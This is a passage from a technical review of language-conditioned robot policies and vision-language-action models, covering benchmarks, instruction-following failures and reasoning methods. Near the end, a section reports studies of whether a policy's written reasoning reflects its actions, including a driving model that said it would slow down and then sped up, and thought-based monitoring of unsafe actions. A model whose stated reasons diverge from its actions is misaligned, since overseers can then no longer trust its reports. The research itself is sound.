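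Sentences worked as well as goal images, which is useful because a user can type a sentence but rarely has a photograph of the finished task. Policies trained on play also did much better than those trained on purposeful demonstrations with the same recording time. LangBC tended to fail after a small error, while the play-trained policies often recovered and tried again, presumably because play includes many awkward positions and recoveries from them.

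The contribution of the uncaptioned play is less clear. None of the five methods trained on the 10,000 captioned clips alone. Restricted LangLfP seems to have kept all of those captions, while LangBC had only 1,800 demonstrations to caption. The extra five and a half hours of play raised success on single tasks from 47 to 69 per cent. But when the policy received the objects' exact positions instead of images, the extra play raised success only from 88.0 to 88.5 per cent. The extra play therefore seems to have mainly improved the robot's vision rather than its understanding of instructions.

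Lynch and Sermanet report that less than 1 per cent of the data needed language. This is correct, since 10,000 captions for 10 million windows is 0.1 per cent, but the windows overlap heavily, so the method saves much less human effort than that figure suggests. The captioned clips add up to between three and six hours of video, and the whole recording is seven hours long. The method does still save effort, because one short sentence per clip is quick to write and nobody had to stage or reset the tasks.

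The last row of the table uses a text encoder pretrained on many languages, which the researchers kept fixed. It gives "shut the door" and "close the door" similar codes, so a policy that has learned one can often follow the other. On about 15,000 instructions reworded with synonyms missing from the training data, the pretrained encoder raised the success rate from 38 to 60 per cent. When the researchers translated the instructions into 16 other languages, the policy still succeeded 56 per cent of the time.

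The policy without that encoder succeeded on 28 per cent of the translated instructions, although it had not been trained on the words. A policy that moved at random succeeded on none. The scene at the start of a test may have revealed some of the tasks.

The tests also used the same simulated desk and objects as the training data, and 74 per cent of the test instructions appeared in the training set.

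### Policies built on vision-language models

LangLfP kept improving as the network grew, whereas LangBC peaked and then got worse. Later systems, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), used far larger networks and collections of recordings, and replaced the pretrained text encoder with a vision-language model (VLM). *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) traces their development from RT-1, which introduced large-scale transformer control in 2022, and RT-2, which introduced the transfer of knowledge from VLMs in 2023, through openly released models in 2024 to several competing ways of generating actions.

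OpenVLA, released in 2024, uses a model made for text to output movements. As Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA divides each dimension of the arm's movement into 256 bins and reassigns the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary to these bins. Predicting an action then works like predicting the next word, and the training objective is still log π(a | s, ℓ). The training data included more than 970,000 trajectories from various robots.

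Many newer models generate continuous movements instead. One of them, π0 (2024), pairs a VLM with a smaller network, the "action expert", and trains it by flow matching. Take a demonstrated movement a₁ and some random noise a₀, and mix them in proportion u, a number between 0 and 1:

a_u = (1 − u) a₀ + u a₁

The network takes the mixture, the camera images and the sentence as input, and learns to predict the difference a₁ − a₀. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adjusts it slightly in the predicted direction until it has a clean movement. Different noise can lead to different movements, so the robot can pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in another. A policy trained on squared error would average the two and hit the obstacle.

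Researchers usually report VLA results on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 whose four main suites have ten tasks each. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for ABot-M0, a current system built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. ABot-M0 succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 trials (96.8 per cent), and in 92 per cent of those on the suite of long tasks. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered versions of these tasks, which vary things such as the camera, the lighting and the wording. Without further training, ABot-M0 succeeded 80.0 per cent of the time on these versions, and 83.9 per cent of the time on those that only reword the instruction.

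### When the scene gives the task away

These scores do not show that the robot follows instructions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the LIBERO test tasks are the training tasks with slightly shifted objects. In most suites each scene also has only one task, so the robot can tell which task to do by recognising the scene, without using the instruction.

The problem was familiar from navigation. In 2019 Thomason, Gordon and Bisk trained agents for navigation and visual question answering with one kind of input withheld. These agents beat published baselines by up to 29 percentage points, and the researchers recommended reporting them as a standard comparison. An agent can also find plausible routes without instructions, and in 2020 Zhou and Small used a policy that received none to record such routes.

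Information theory gives a limit on how much a sentence can help. The entropy H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the policy has the camera image v. The mutual information I(a; ℓ | v) measures how much the sentence improves the prediction of the action a, and it cannot exceed that uncertainty:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Suppose 99 of the 100 demonstrations in a kitchen scene open the drawer and one puts a bowl on the stove. The entropy of the sentence given the image, H(ℓ | v), is −0.99 log 0.99 − 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.056. If the scene had ten equally common tasks, it would be log 10 = 2.3. *APT* (2026) shows that removing the sentence raises the best possible loss by at most H(ℓ | v), which is only 0.056 with the 99-to-1 split. A policy that uses only the image is also simpler, so training tends to find it first.

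Robot datasets often resemble this kitchen, because an operator sets up a scene and repeats one task in it. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2 per cent of the instructions in VLA training sets were linguistically unique. Play data from a single desk is better, since the same view can precede many activities. Even there, the next action is easy to predict when the gripper is already holding the drawer handle.

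The simplest test is to remove the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with three trained VLAs. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a separate model that never received instructions. The table gives LIBERO success rates in per cent.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
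| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed at test time | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | Removed at test time | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | Removed at test time | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| Lian and colleagues' model | Given | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
| Lian and colleagues' model | Never given | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |

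The Goal column is the exception because all ten of its tasks share one scene. A robot that always did the same task would score 10 per cent, and three of the four models scored almost exactly that. In the other suites, OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, lost between 0 and 14 percentage points.

π0 seems to depend much more on the sentence, but an empty instruction is also an input it never met in training, and may simply have disrupted it. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic one such as "do something". With that paper's own steering method added, π0 still averaged 62.5 per cent, and 5.4 per cent on Goal. Training a model without instructions avoids the confusion, so Lian and colleagues' result is the cleanest evidence that the image is enough for three of the four suites.

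Fei and colleagues also blanked the instruction, but reported that OpenVLA-OFT's only large drop was on the Long suite. They attributed this to long tasks needing more guidance. The other studies all found that performance collapsed on the Goal suite, where the scene alone does not determine the task, and their result is more believable.

Lian and colleagues looked for the same effect outside LIBERO. On 24 household tasks in another simulator, RoboCasa, a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, and one trained with them 47.8 per cent. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, but the first is over 60 per cent higher, so instructions seem to carry useful information in more varied recordings.

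A second kind of test changes the words but keeps the task. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot. Fei and colleagues used a language model to reword instructions, such as calling a plate a flat surface for holding food. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent, π0's from 94.2 to 61.0 and OpenVLA's from 76.5 to 26.8.

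Fei and colleagues concluded that models tend to ignore instructions completely. That fits the blank-instruction results for OpenVLA-OFT but not these larger drops, because changing the words would not affect a policy that ignored them. Unfamiliar wording can evidently worsen a policy's performance even if the policy gets little useful information from the instructions it was trained on.

The most informative test asks for a different task that is possible in the same scene. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" with both on the table. Success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot usually still picked up the original object. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 such tasks, LIBERO-CF. They recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot completed the instructed task, and whether it did the scene's training task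 instead:

| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the training task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In 61 per cent of trials, π0.5 completed a different task from the one requested, which a robot that followed the instruction but lacked the skill would not do. Some failures could still reflect a lack of skill, because the robots had no demonstrations of the new tasks in these scenes.

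To separate the two explanations, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the training task. Across the 15 tasks they tested, average success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, and the gripper touched the named object in 64 per cent of trials instead of 39. The familiar object had been drawing the robot away from tasks it could do. Lack of skill must account for much of the remaining failures.

Hou and Zhao's tests show which parts of a sentence matter to the policy. They wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and gave π0.5 20 attempts at each. It had succeeded in 93.8 per cent of attempts at the original tasks, but managed only 21.4 per cent at the new ones:

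- **A different object to pick up:** 29.3 per cent, ranging from 0 to 80 per cent between tasks.
- **A different drawer action:** 31.7 per cent.
- **A different description of where the object is:** 11.0 per cent.
- **A different destination:** 0 per cent, in 260 attempts at 13 tasks.

Some of the changed destinations were in the Goal suite, where π0.5 must use the sentence to tell the ten training tasks apart. It can therefore match a familiar sentence to a familiar movement, but it does not combine a known object with a new destination. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that the robot could put the bowl on the stove and turn on the stove when given each command separately, but failed when one instruction asked for both.

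### Several instructions for one scene

If policies ignore the sentence because each scene has only one task, recording several tasks per scene should fix this. Results on the Goal suite suggest that it does, at least for the recorded tasks. Ordinary cloning on the suite's ten tasks gives success rates above 95 per cent with the instruction and 10 per cent or less without it, so the policy does learn to use the words when the scene alone doesn't identify the task.

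Recording every scene several times is expensive. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, instead add counterfactual labels, which are instructions that the robot could have followed at some point in a recording but did not. A label alone would be useless to a cloned policy, because the recorded actions would contradict it. The method therefore also generates actions to go with it:

1. Split each recording wherever the robot's heading changes quickly, and name each piece with a simple command such as "turn left" or "go forward".
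2. Train a small policy to carry out these simple commands. The names come directly from the movements, so this policy cannot predict the actions well without them.
3. At each split, show the image to a VLM and ask for another instruction that would make sense there, along with the simple command that would begin it. Where the robot turned right towards a hallway, the VLM might suggest going to the door on the left, starting with "turn left".
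4. Have the small policy generate the next few actions for that command, and add them to the training set as an alternative ending with the new instruction.

The method needs no new images because each alternative ending is a short sequence of actions (eight steps in the navigation version) that starts from a recorded view.

Glossop and colleagues justify the design with another bound. Write c for the simple command that describes an action. Since c depends only on the action, the instruction ℓ can say no more about c than about the action itself:

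I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ I(c; ℓ | v) = H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

The right-hand side is large if many simple commands occur at the same view and each instruction implies one of them. It is 0 at a junction where the recordings only go forward. With four equally common commands, each implied by its own instructions, it is log 4 ≈ 1.39. A larger value means a policy can gain more from using the sentence, though it won't necessarily use the sentence well.

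For navigation, the researchers used existing recordings that had no instructions. A VLM wrote ordinary descriptions of what the robot had done, and the method added 86,000 alternative endings. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter VLM on the combined data and trained an otherwise identical policy on the descriptions alone. They then tested both policies on a real robot in hallways, a kitchen and a park, with five attempts at each of 27 instructions, such as "Move along the wall on the left".

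The counterfactual labels raised success by 27 per cent, which appears to mean percentage points, since the paper also says that success roughly doubled. Without these labels, the policy drove competently but took generic routes. It did well on instructions such as "move between the rows of chairs", where avoiding collisions is nearly enough, but badly when it had to drive up to a particular object.

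The researchers also generated 500,000 counterfactual instructions and actions for 60,000 recordings of a robot arm. On six real tasks with distracting objects on the table, success again roughly doubled. Without the distractors, the two policies did about equally well. The labels helped only when the image did not reveal the task, which supports the explanation as well as the method.

Eleven people checked 440 of the navigation labels and judged about 70 per cent of the counterfactual ones and 60 per cent of the ordinary descriptions correct. A common fault was an alternative ending in which the robot would probably hit something, although the trained robot still avoided collisions well.

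Hou and Zhao's experiments with extra demonstrations were less encouraging. They used a program to record demonstrations of new tasks in existing LIBERO scenes, then fine-tuned π0.5 on them. Training on one new task raised success on it from 4 to 90 per cent. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised average success on the new ones from 0 to 28 per cent, but that average was only 4 per cent when the training set included all 40 original tasks. Training on 16 new tasks from three suites lowered success on those tasks from 26 to 6 per cent.

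Hou and Zhao attribute their results to a fundamental limit on what VLAs can learn, but their training setup could also be the cause. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights on a single consumer graphics card, eight examples at a time, and scored each task on only five or ten attempts. A policy that gets worse at the tasks it is training on probably has a problem with its training, whatever labels it uses. Glossop and colleagues also spread their new instructions over tens of thousands of recordings, which makes it harder for a policy to memorise a few scenes.

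Other remedies leave the demonstrations as they are. Fang and colleagues compute the robot's action twice, with the sentence and without it, and exaggerate the difference:

action = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the policy would move the arm 2 cm left without the sentence and 1 cm left with it. The sentence shifts the movement 1 cm to the right, which is too little. Setting ω = 3 triples that shift, so the arm moves 1 cm right. On LIBERO-CF, this method raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent, and to 21.7 per cent when a separately trained policy without language supplied a_without.

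Lian and colleagues instead change the training objective, adding a reward for log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v), which is high when the sentence ℓ makes the demonstrated action a more probable than the image v alone does. On four tasks in simulated scenes unlike the training recordings, success rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. But the new objective cannot teach the policy distinctions that the recordings lack. If every demonstration in a kitchen shows the drawer being opened, the image already determines the sentence, so H(ℓ | v) is zero there, and the policy has to learn from other scenes what "put the bowl on the stove" means.

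## Descriptions of subtasks, movements and reasons within a demonstration (from 2021)

An instruction such as "heat the egg" covers dozens of actions, so it gives little guidance about any one of them. Some researchers therefore describe each subtask or movement within a demonstration, or the reason for it. LangLfP also used captions of short clips, but its policy only followed the captions and didn't write any. Since 2021, researchers have trained policies to write such descriptions and then act on them.

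If z is the text, the policy has two factors:

π(z, a | s, ℓ) = π(z | s, ℓ) × π(a | s, ℓ, z)

One factor generates the text z, and the other predicts an action given z. Behaviour cloning can train both if each demonstration includes z. Operators don't normally explain every movement as they make it, so the methods differ mainly in where z comes from.

### Subtasks, with most descriptions missing

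*Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021) uses ALFRED, a set of simulated homes with 8,055 demonstrations of household tasks and step-by-step instructions for them. Its model, (SL)³, has a controller and an executor. The controller turns a goal such as "slice a tomato" into a written list of subtasks ("find the knife", "pick up the knife" and so on). The executor takes one subtask description at a time, along with the camera images, and outputs actions until it outputs STOP. The controller gets no images, so it cannot change the plan when something goes wrong.

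Only 2,000 of the 21,000 training examples had descriptions, and none showed which actions belonged to which description. Training fills in what is missing by repeating three steps:

1. Divide each demonstration where the executor finds the actions most probable, given the descriptions in order.
2. For demonstrations without descriptions, have another network write one for each segment, based on the goal, the segment's actions and the next segment's actions.
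3. Retrain all the networks on the result.

There are 1.9 million ways to divide 50 actions into six subtasks. But the executor's choices depend only on the current subtask, so the best way to divide the first 30 actions doesn't depend on what follows. Dynamic programming can therefore find the best division in roughly 50² × 6 = 15,000 steps. In the first round the executor is still untrained, so a simple statistical model of the action sequences sets the boundaries between subtasks.

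With every description available, (SL)³ completed 53 per cent of subtasks, compared with 25 per cent for a policy that mapped goals directly to actions. With a tenth of the descriptions, (SL)³ still beat that policy by about 25 percentage points.

The finding that 5 to 10 per cent of the annotations are enough comes from an offline test, which counts how often the predicted actions exactly match the recorded ones and ignores which object the robot selects. The score was 56 per cent with a tenth of the descriptions and 58 with all of them. Training on the annotated tenth alone gave 52, so inferring the missing descriptions recovered four of the six points lost. Starting without a pretrained language model gave 49. Supplying the true boundaries raised the score to 65, which suggests that finding the boundaries was a bigger problem than the missing text. (The 21,000 examples outnumber the demonstrations,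 presumably because several people described each one. The share of distinct demonstrations with a description may therefore be above a tenth.)

(SL)³ had a success rate of zero on whole tasks. Even with all the descriptions, it completed only 15 per cent of the subtasks that required navigation. If a task has four such subtasks and they succeed independently, the chance of completing them all is 0.05 per cent. The demonstrations never show anyone searching for an object, so imitation could not teach the system to search. With a tenth of the descriptions, its success rate rose to 16.1 per cent when it used the navigation module from another system, HLSM, and to 40.4 per cent when it used a planner that knew the true layout. HLSM itself reached 17.2 per cent.

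The controller also wrote plausible plans for some goals outside the dataset because it was pretrained on text, but it could not check those plans against the world. For example, given the goal "clean the bowl then slice it", it planned to fetch a knife and slice the bowl.

Current policies are still weak at choosing the next step. *CoachSI* (2026) describes a pretrained robot policy that completes the first step of a task and then stalls. Training it on successes achieved with language coaching improved it on 14 of 18 tasks, and its success rate at filling a kettle rose from 18.3 to 70.0 per cent. The policy already had the skills it needed, since training changed only its prediction of what happens next and left the weights that produce its movements frozen.

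### Naming the next movement

A robot arm moves in much the same way for "pour a cup" and "pick up a Coke can" until it has picked up the object. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) designed *RT-H* to exploit this overlap. At each step, a VLM with 55 billion parameters predicts a short phrase such as "move arm forward", then uses the phrase, the image and the task to predict the action. Making these predictions one after the other would double the delay, so the model predicts the next step's phrase at the same time as the current action.

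The researchers found that people labelled the phrases inconsistently and misjudged directions because of the camera angle, so they wrote a program instead. It measures how the arm, base and gripper move, drops the small changes and names the rest in order of size. For example, if the arm is mostly moving forward while the gripper starts to close, the phrase is "move arm forward and close gripper". The program produced more than 2,500 phrases at no annotation cost.

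The program computes each phrase from the recorded action, so the phrase adds no information about the demonstration. A perfect learner would gain nothing from predicting the phrase before the action, so any improvement must come from making the action easier to learn to predict.

The researchers trained on 100,000 demonstrations and tested eight difficult tasks, such as opening a pistachio jar, ten times each. RT-H succeeded in 40 per cent of trials and RT-2, which has the same architecture but predicts actions directly, in 25 per cent. With 80 trials per method, that gap is about two standard errors. On held-out recordings from the newer and more varied tasks, the error in the predicted actions fell from 27.7 with RT-2 to 23.6 with RT-H, and to 17.8 when RT-H received the correct phrase. Much of RT-H's remaining error therefore came from choosing the wrong phrase.

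Each phrase can produce different movements in different tasks. "Move arm forward" made the arm tilt towards a napkin dispenser in one task, and dip and turn to avoid a cereal dispenser in another. A programmer would struggle to write one "forward" routine that did both.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (June 2026) also favours text about movement. It compares policies trained to write different kinds of text before acting, using the simulated benchmark VLABench. A policy that wrote nothing succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time. Writing the next movement added 4.1 percentage points, but writing only the goal, the plan, the current subtask or a reason lowered success by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Combining movements with reasons added 5.2 points, and the full set of descriptions and coordinates added 8.2.

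### Corrections in words

A policy that acts on phrases is also easy to correct. If RT-H starts to close its gripper too early, an operator can interrupt and type or say "move arm forward". The new phrase replaces the predicted one, and the model predicts the movement from it and the scene. With these corrections, RT-H succeeded almost every time on the eight tasks, which again suggests that its main weakness is choosing the phrase.

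Belkhale and colleagues then used the corrections as training data, collecting 30 successful corrected episodes per task. They retrained the model to predict the operators' phrases from the images, mixing in the original data so that it kept its other abilities. They did not use the corrections to train the part that turns phrases into actions. Average success rose from 40 to 63 per cent, with nobody intervening. The method resembles DAgger, except that the expert supplies a few words instead of an exact movement.

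When the researchers also trained on the actions from the corrected episodes, success reached only about 49 per cent. Those actions came from the model itself and were sometimes poor. For example, the robot learned to barely move after grasping a jar lid.

For comparison, operators also corrected RT-2 for 30 episodes per task by steering the robot with virtual-reality controllers. Training on these corrections lowered its success rate from 25 to 13 per cent. The researchers suspect that the operators' movements differed too much from the original data. This is weak evidence against steering in general, because the method had only one round of corrections and training evidently damaged the policy, but it shows that a small set of corrections in words can be safer to learn from.

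Corrections given in words can fail too. After retraining, the robot usually grasped an oatmeal packet but then kept predicting "close gripper". The researchers could at least see the repeated phrase and knew that examples of "move arm up" might fix it. An operator also depends on the model to carry out a phrase well. If "move arm left" makes the arm overshoot the bowl, steering by hand may be quicker.

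More recent work tries to automate the corrections a person would give. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) keeps the robot policy frozen and trains a second model to give it instructions. A VLM narrates the robot's behaviour, and a search tries instructions similar to those narrations. The second model learns from the instructions that work better than repeating the original one. A calibration step discourages it from intervening in unfamiliar situations, where its instructions could make things worse.

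### Imitating reasons

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) proposed training agents on recordings of people thinking aloud as they act, such as narrated gameplay videos. Their experiment instead used demonstrations from a hand-coded program that solves missions in BabyAI, a grid of nine rooms with doors, keys and coloured objects. Rules translated the program's internal plan into sentences such as "open red door to explore", producing a million demonstrations with a thought at every step.

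One network writes a thought z and another chooses an action a. With o for what the agent sees, training minimises:

Σ [ −α log π(z_t | ℓ, o₁…o_t, z₁…z_{t−1}) − log π(a_t | ℓ, o₁…o_t, z_t) ]

The sum runs over the steps t. Setting α = 2 gives errors in the thoughts twice the weight of errors in the actions. During training, the action network's input shifts gradually from the program's thoughts to the agent's own. This shift was necessary because an earlier version, trained only on correct thoughts, alternated between bad plans in testing, as it had no training in recovering from one.

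The agent learned faster than one trained with ordinary behaviour cloning and finished with a higher success rate. It also outperformed that agent on missions that were longer or more complicated than most of those in training. When it was given the program's thoughts instead of its own, it solved nearly all of even the hardest missions. As with RT-H, the agent could carry out a good plan but often failed to come up with one.

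A version of RT-2 had already planned subtasks in text before acting on a real robot. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the text to movements and object locations. Before each action, their version of OpenVLA restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current subtask, explains it and names the next movement. It then gives the image coordinates of the gripper and the objects. Pretrained models took seven days to label 2.5 million steps from existing demonstrations. Detectors found the objects, a program named the movements, and Google's Gemini model wrote the plans and explanations.

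The researchers tested the policy on a real arm with familiar and unfamiliar objects and instructions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Familiar camera position | New camera position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no reasoning | 44 | 30 |
| Reasoning about subtasks only | 48 | 48 |
| Full reasoning | 66 | 64 |

Text about subtasks helped mainly with the new camera position, while text about movements and object locations helped with both positions. The model ran more slowly because it had to generate about 350 tokens per step instead of 7. Reusing the plan for several steps recovered some of the lost speed.

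In Thought Cloning, the BabyAI program's thoughts came from the plan that produced its actions. Gemini, by contrast, was given an instruction, a description of the scene and the recorded movements, and wrote reasons that fitted them. At the mug table, it could explain the demonstrated path as staying near the person or as keeping away from the laptop. Such explanations can help a policy predict actions, but they cannot establish what the demonstrator wanted.

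### What accounts for the gains

These results have several possible explanations. Text may divide a task into smaller steps that the policy can recombine, or shared words may help the policy learn what different tasks have in common. The meaning of the text may also matter less than the extra training labels or the extra computation used to write it.

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) tested the last possibility most directly, on 90 simulated tasks from LIBERO. One policy processed meaningless "thinking tokens" before acting, to add computation without content. Another used reasoning dropout, which meant it trained on some examples with reasoning and some without, then generated no reasoning during the test. The results appear below with the most informative ablations from the other studies.

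| Study | What the comparison changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Divides demonstrations into subtasks, with the same descriptions | Subtask success rises from 39% to 53% |
| Belkhale and colleagues | Replaces each phrase with an arbitrary number | Much worse |
| Belkhale and colleagues | Replaces phrases with numbered clusters of similar actions | Slightly worse on average |
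| Hu and Clune | Removes training on thoughts, with nearly the same network | Slower learning, lower final success |
| Chen and colleagues | Adds meaningless tokens to a plain policy | 3.8 points worse |
| Chen and colleagues | Trains with reasoning but writes none in the test | 89.4%, against 90.8% with reasoning written out |

Extra computation is the least convincing explanation, because meaningless tokens made the policy worse. Hu and Clune's control also shows that their agent did not do better just because its network was larger. But it cannot show whether the thoughts had to be in words, because it removed the labels along with the language.

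Much of the benefit on LIBERO came from the extra labels, because the policy did almost as well without writing out any reasoning at test time. But it was important that the policy learned to produce the reasoning. When Chen and colleagues gave it the reasoning as an input during training without training it to produce that text, success rose by only 2.9 points over the plain policy, compared with 5.4 points when they trained it first on reasoning and then on actions. On a more varied set of real tasks, writing out the reasoning still gave the best results, but it slowed the robot from more than three actions a second to about one.

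The June 2026 study extended this approach with ERVLA, a policy trained on automatically written reasoning for 978,743 demonstrations. Writing reasoning before every action became less effective as the researchers added datasets. They attribute this to mistakes in the text carrying over into the actions. ERVLA therefore trains with reasoning dropout and acts without writing any reasoning. It succeeded on 86.9 per cent of the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.8 per cent for a version trained without the reasoning labels.

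RT-H gives the best evidence that shared structure helps. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, but that similarity is lost when arbitrary numbers replace the phrases. The numbers identify exactly the same movements, so having a label for each movement cannot explain why the phrases worked better. The clusters show that some of the benefit doesn't need language, and they did better than phrases on the two pistachio-jar tasks, which need precise movements.

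Splitting a task into smaller steps seems to matter most when the task is long. In ALFRED, both hierarchical policies had the same descriptions, but only (SL)³ learned a separate skill for each subtask. In the later robot studies, text that described only subtasks helped from the new camera position, but it did little from the familiar one and slightly lowered success on VLABench. These results may be weaker partly because the tasks were shorter. Putting a carrot on a plate, for example, has few steps to recombine. The policies also still had to work out the movement from the image.

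### Whether the written reason causes the action

A policy can give a sensible reason for an action but choose the action on other grounds. Hu and Clune found that their agent nearly always announced actions such as picking up an object or opening a door before doing them. They could therefore prevent almost all of the actions they had declared unsafe by stopping the agent when its thoughts mentioned one. This makes the thoughts useful for monitoring, but they could predict actions without causing them.

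A better test is to change the text and see whether the action changes. Zawalski and colleagues did this on their hardest tasks. A person could interrupt once per attempt with advice such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to include it. Success rose by 48 percentage points, from 32 per cent. Policies without written reasoning improved less when given the same kind of advice through their instructions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that supplying the correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success on tasks where language alone determines the goal.

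So replacing the text can change the action. The text may have less influence in ordinary use, when the policy can also produce the action directly from the same image and instruction that produced the reason. A policy that scores 89.4 per cent without writing anything can clearly do this. The effect also depends on the kind of text. "Move arm left" has a strong effect because it nearly specifies the action, but it doesn't explain why the arm should go left.

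In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. They studied driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then output a path. In 200 examples, reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

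They then trained a critic to check whether each stage agreed with the others, and rewarded a driving model when the stages did agree. Of this model's outputs, 61.4 per cent were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model trained only to improve its path, but its path error was about 4 per cent higher. Gemini had labelled the critic's training data and also scored the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent. Consistency is also necessary but not sufficient to show that the reason led to the path, since a model can choose a path and then write a reason that fits.

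To get closer to a causal test, the researchers edited hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 driving scenes. One model generated text saying it should slow down, but then sped up. The model trained with the critic mentioned the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for the best of the other models, a difference of about two scenes.

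## Language that says which features of a demonstration matter (from 2021)

Demonstrators know what they wanted and can say so, whereas the reasons a model writes for someone else's demonstration are only guesses. Some learners treat what people say as evidence about the reward, so a sentence makes some candidate rewards more probable and others less, much as a demonstration does in IRL.

### Comments on what the learner just did

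In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020, published at a conference in 2021), Sumers, Ho and colleagues let people comment in any way they liked. In their online game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, but couldn't see the values. A teacher who could see them then typed a message. Each pair played ten rounds.

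The artificial learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with one weight for each of the nine combinations of colour and shape. It turns each comment into a number ζ for how positive the comment sounds, and a list f of how much each feature is involved. It then assumes that

ζ = f · w + noise

and estimates the weights w by Bayesian linear regression. Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, and every comment updates these beliefs. How the learner fills in f depends on the kind of comment:

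| Kind of comment | Example | Features in f | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Those of the objects just collected | 63% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Those the comment names | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | Those of the objects in that corner | 6% |

Suppose the learner has just collected three blue squares and a pink circle, and the teacher's praise scores +17. The list f is then 0.75 for blue squares and 0.25 for pink circles, and the estimated weights rise to 19.8 and 6.6. These weights overshoot the true range, but the learner only needs to know which objects are better. The pink circle gets credit even if it was worthless, so praise is ambiguous in the same way as a demonstration. The description "The light-blue squares are high valued" scores +13 and changes only the weight for blue squares. Teachers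 tended to describe features at first and switch to praise as the learner improved.

A "pragmatic" version of the learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a bare comment like "pink circles" as approval, and it lowers the weights of every feature the comment leaves out. The second assumption is a stronger form of the one that allowed "stay away from the laptop" to rule out the person at the mug table.

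After collecting data from 104 pairs of people, the researchers recruited 148 more to teach the artificial learners live. The pragmatic learner averaged 42.8 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 34.7 per cent for the literal learner, which lacked the two assumptions, and 35.0 per cent for a neural network trained on the earlier games. Human learners averaged 44.3 per cent, but they could also see their scores. The assumptions helped most when the learners received only descriptive comments. In that case, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 per cent and the literal one 40.6 per cent.

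These results depend on a very small world, where a short list of search patterns was enough to recognise people's names for the colours and shapes. The researchers also tuned the strength of the pragmatic assumptions to the game.

### What a choice of words reveals

A request such as "I'd like the JetBlue flight" identifies a flight and also suggests why the user wants it. If the JetBlue flight is the most expensive, the choice alone could just as well reflect a preference for expensive flights. The wording makes a preference for JetBlue more likely, although the user may have named the airline only because that was the quickest way to identify the flight.

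Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that allows for both possibilities. With u for the user's words, θ for their preferences and M for the available flights, the probability of the words is:

p(u | θ, M) = α p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) p_reward(u | θ)

The first term covers words chosen to get the best available flight booked, and the second covers words chosen to describe the preferences, whatever the options are. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the words into a probability for each θ, which is updated with the next request.

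As an invented example, suppose p_action for "the JetBlue flight" is 0.1 whichever preference the user has, while p_reward is 0.3 if the user likes JetBlue and 0.02 if the user likes expensive flights. With α = 0.5, the totals are 0.20 and 0.06. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user likes JetBlue rises to 77 per cent. It would stay at 50 per cent with p_action alone and rise to 94 per cent with p_reward alone.

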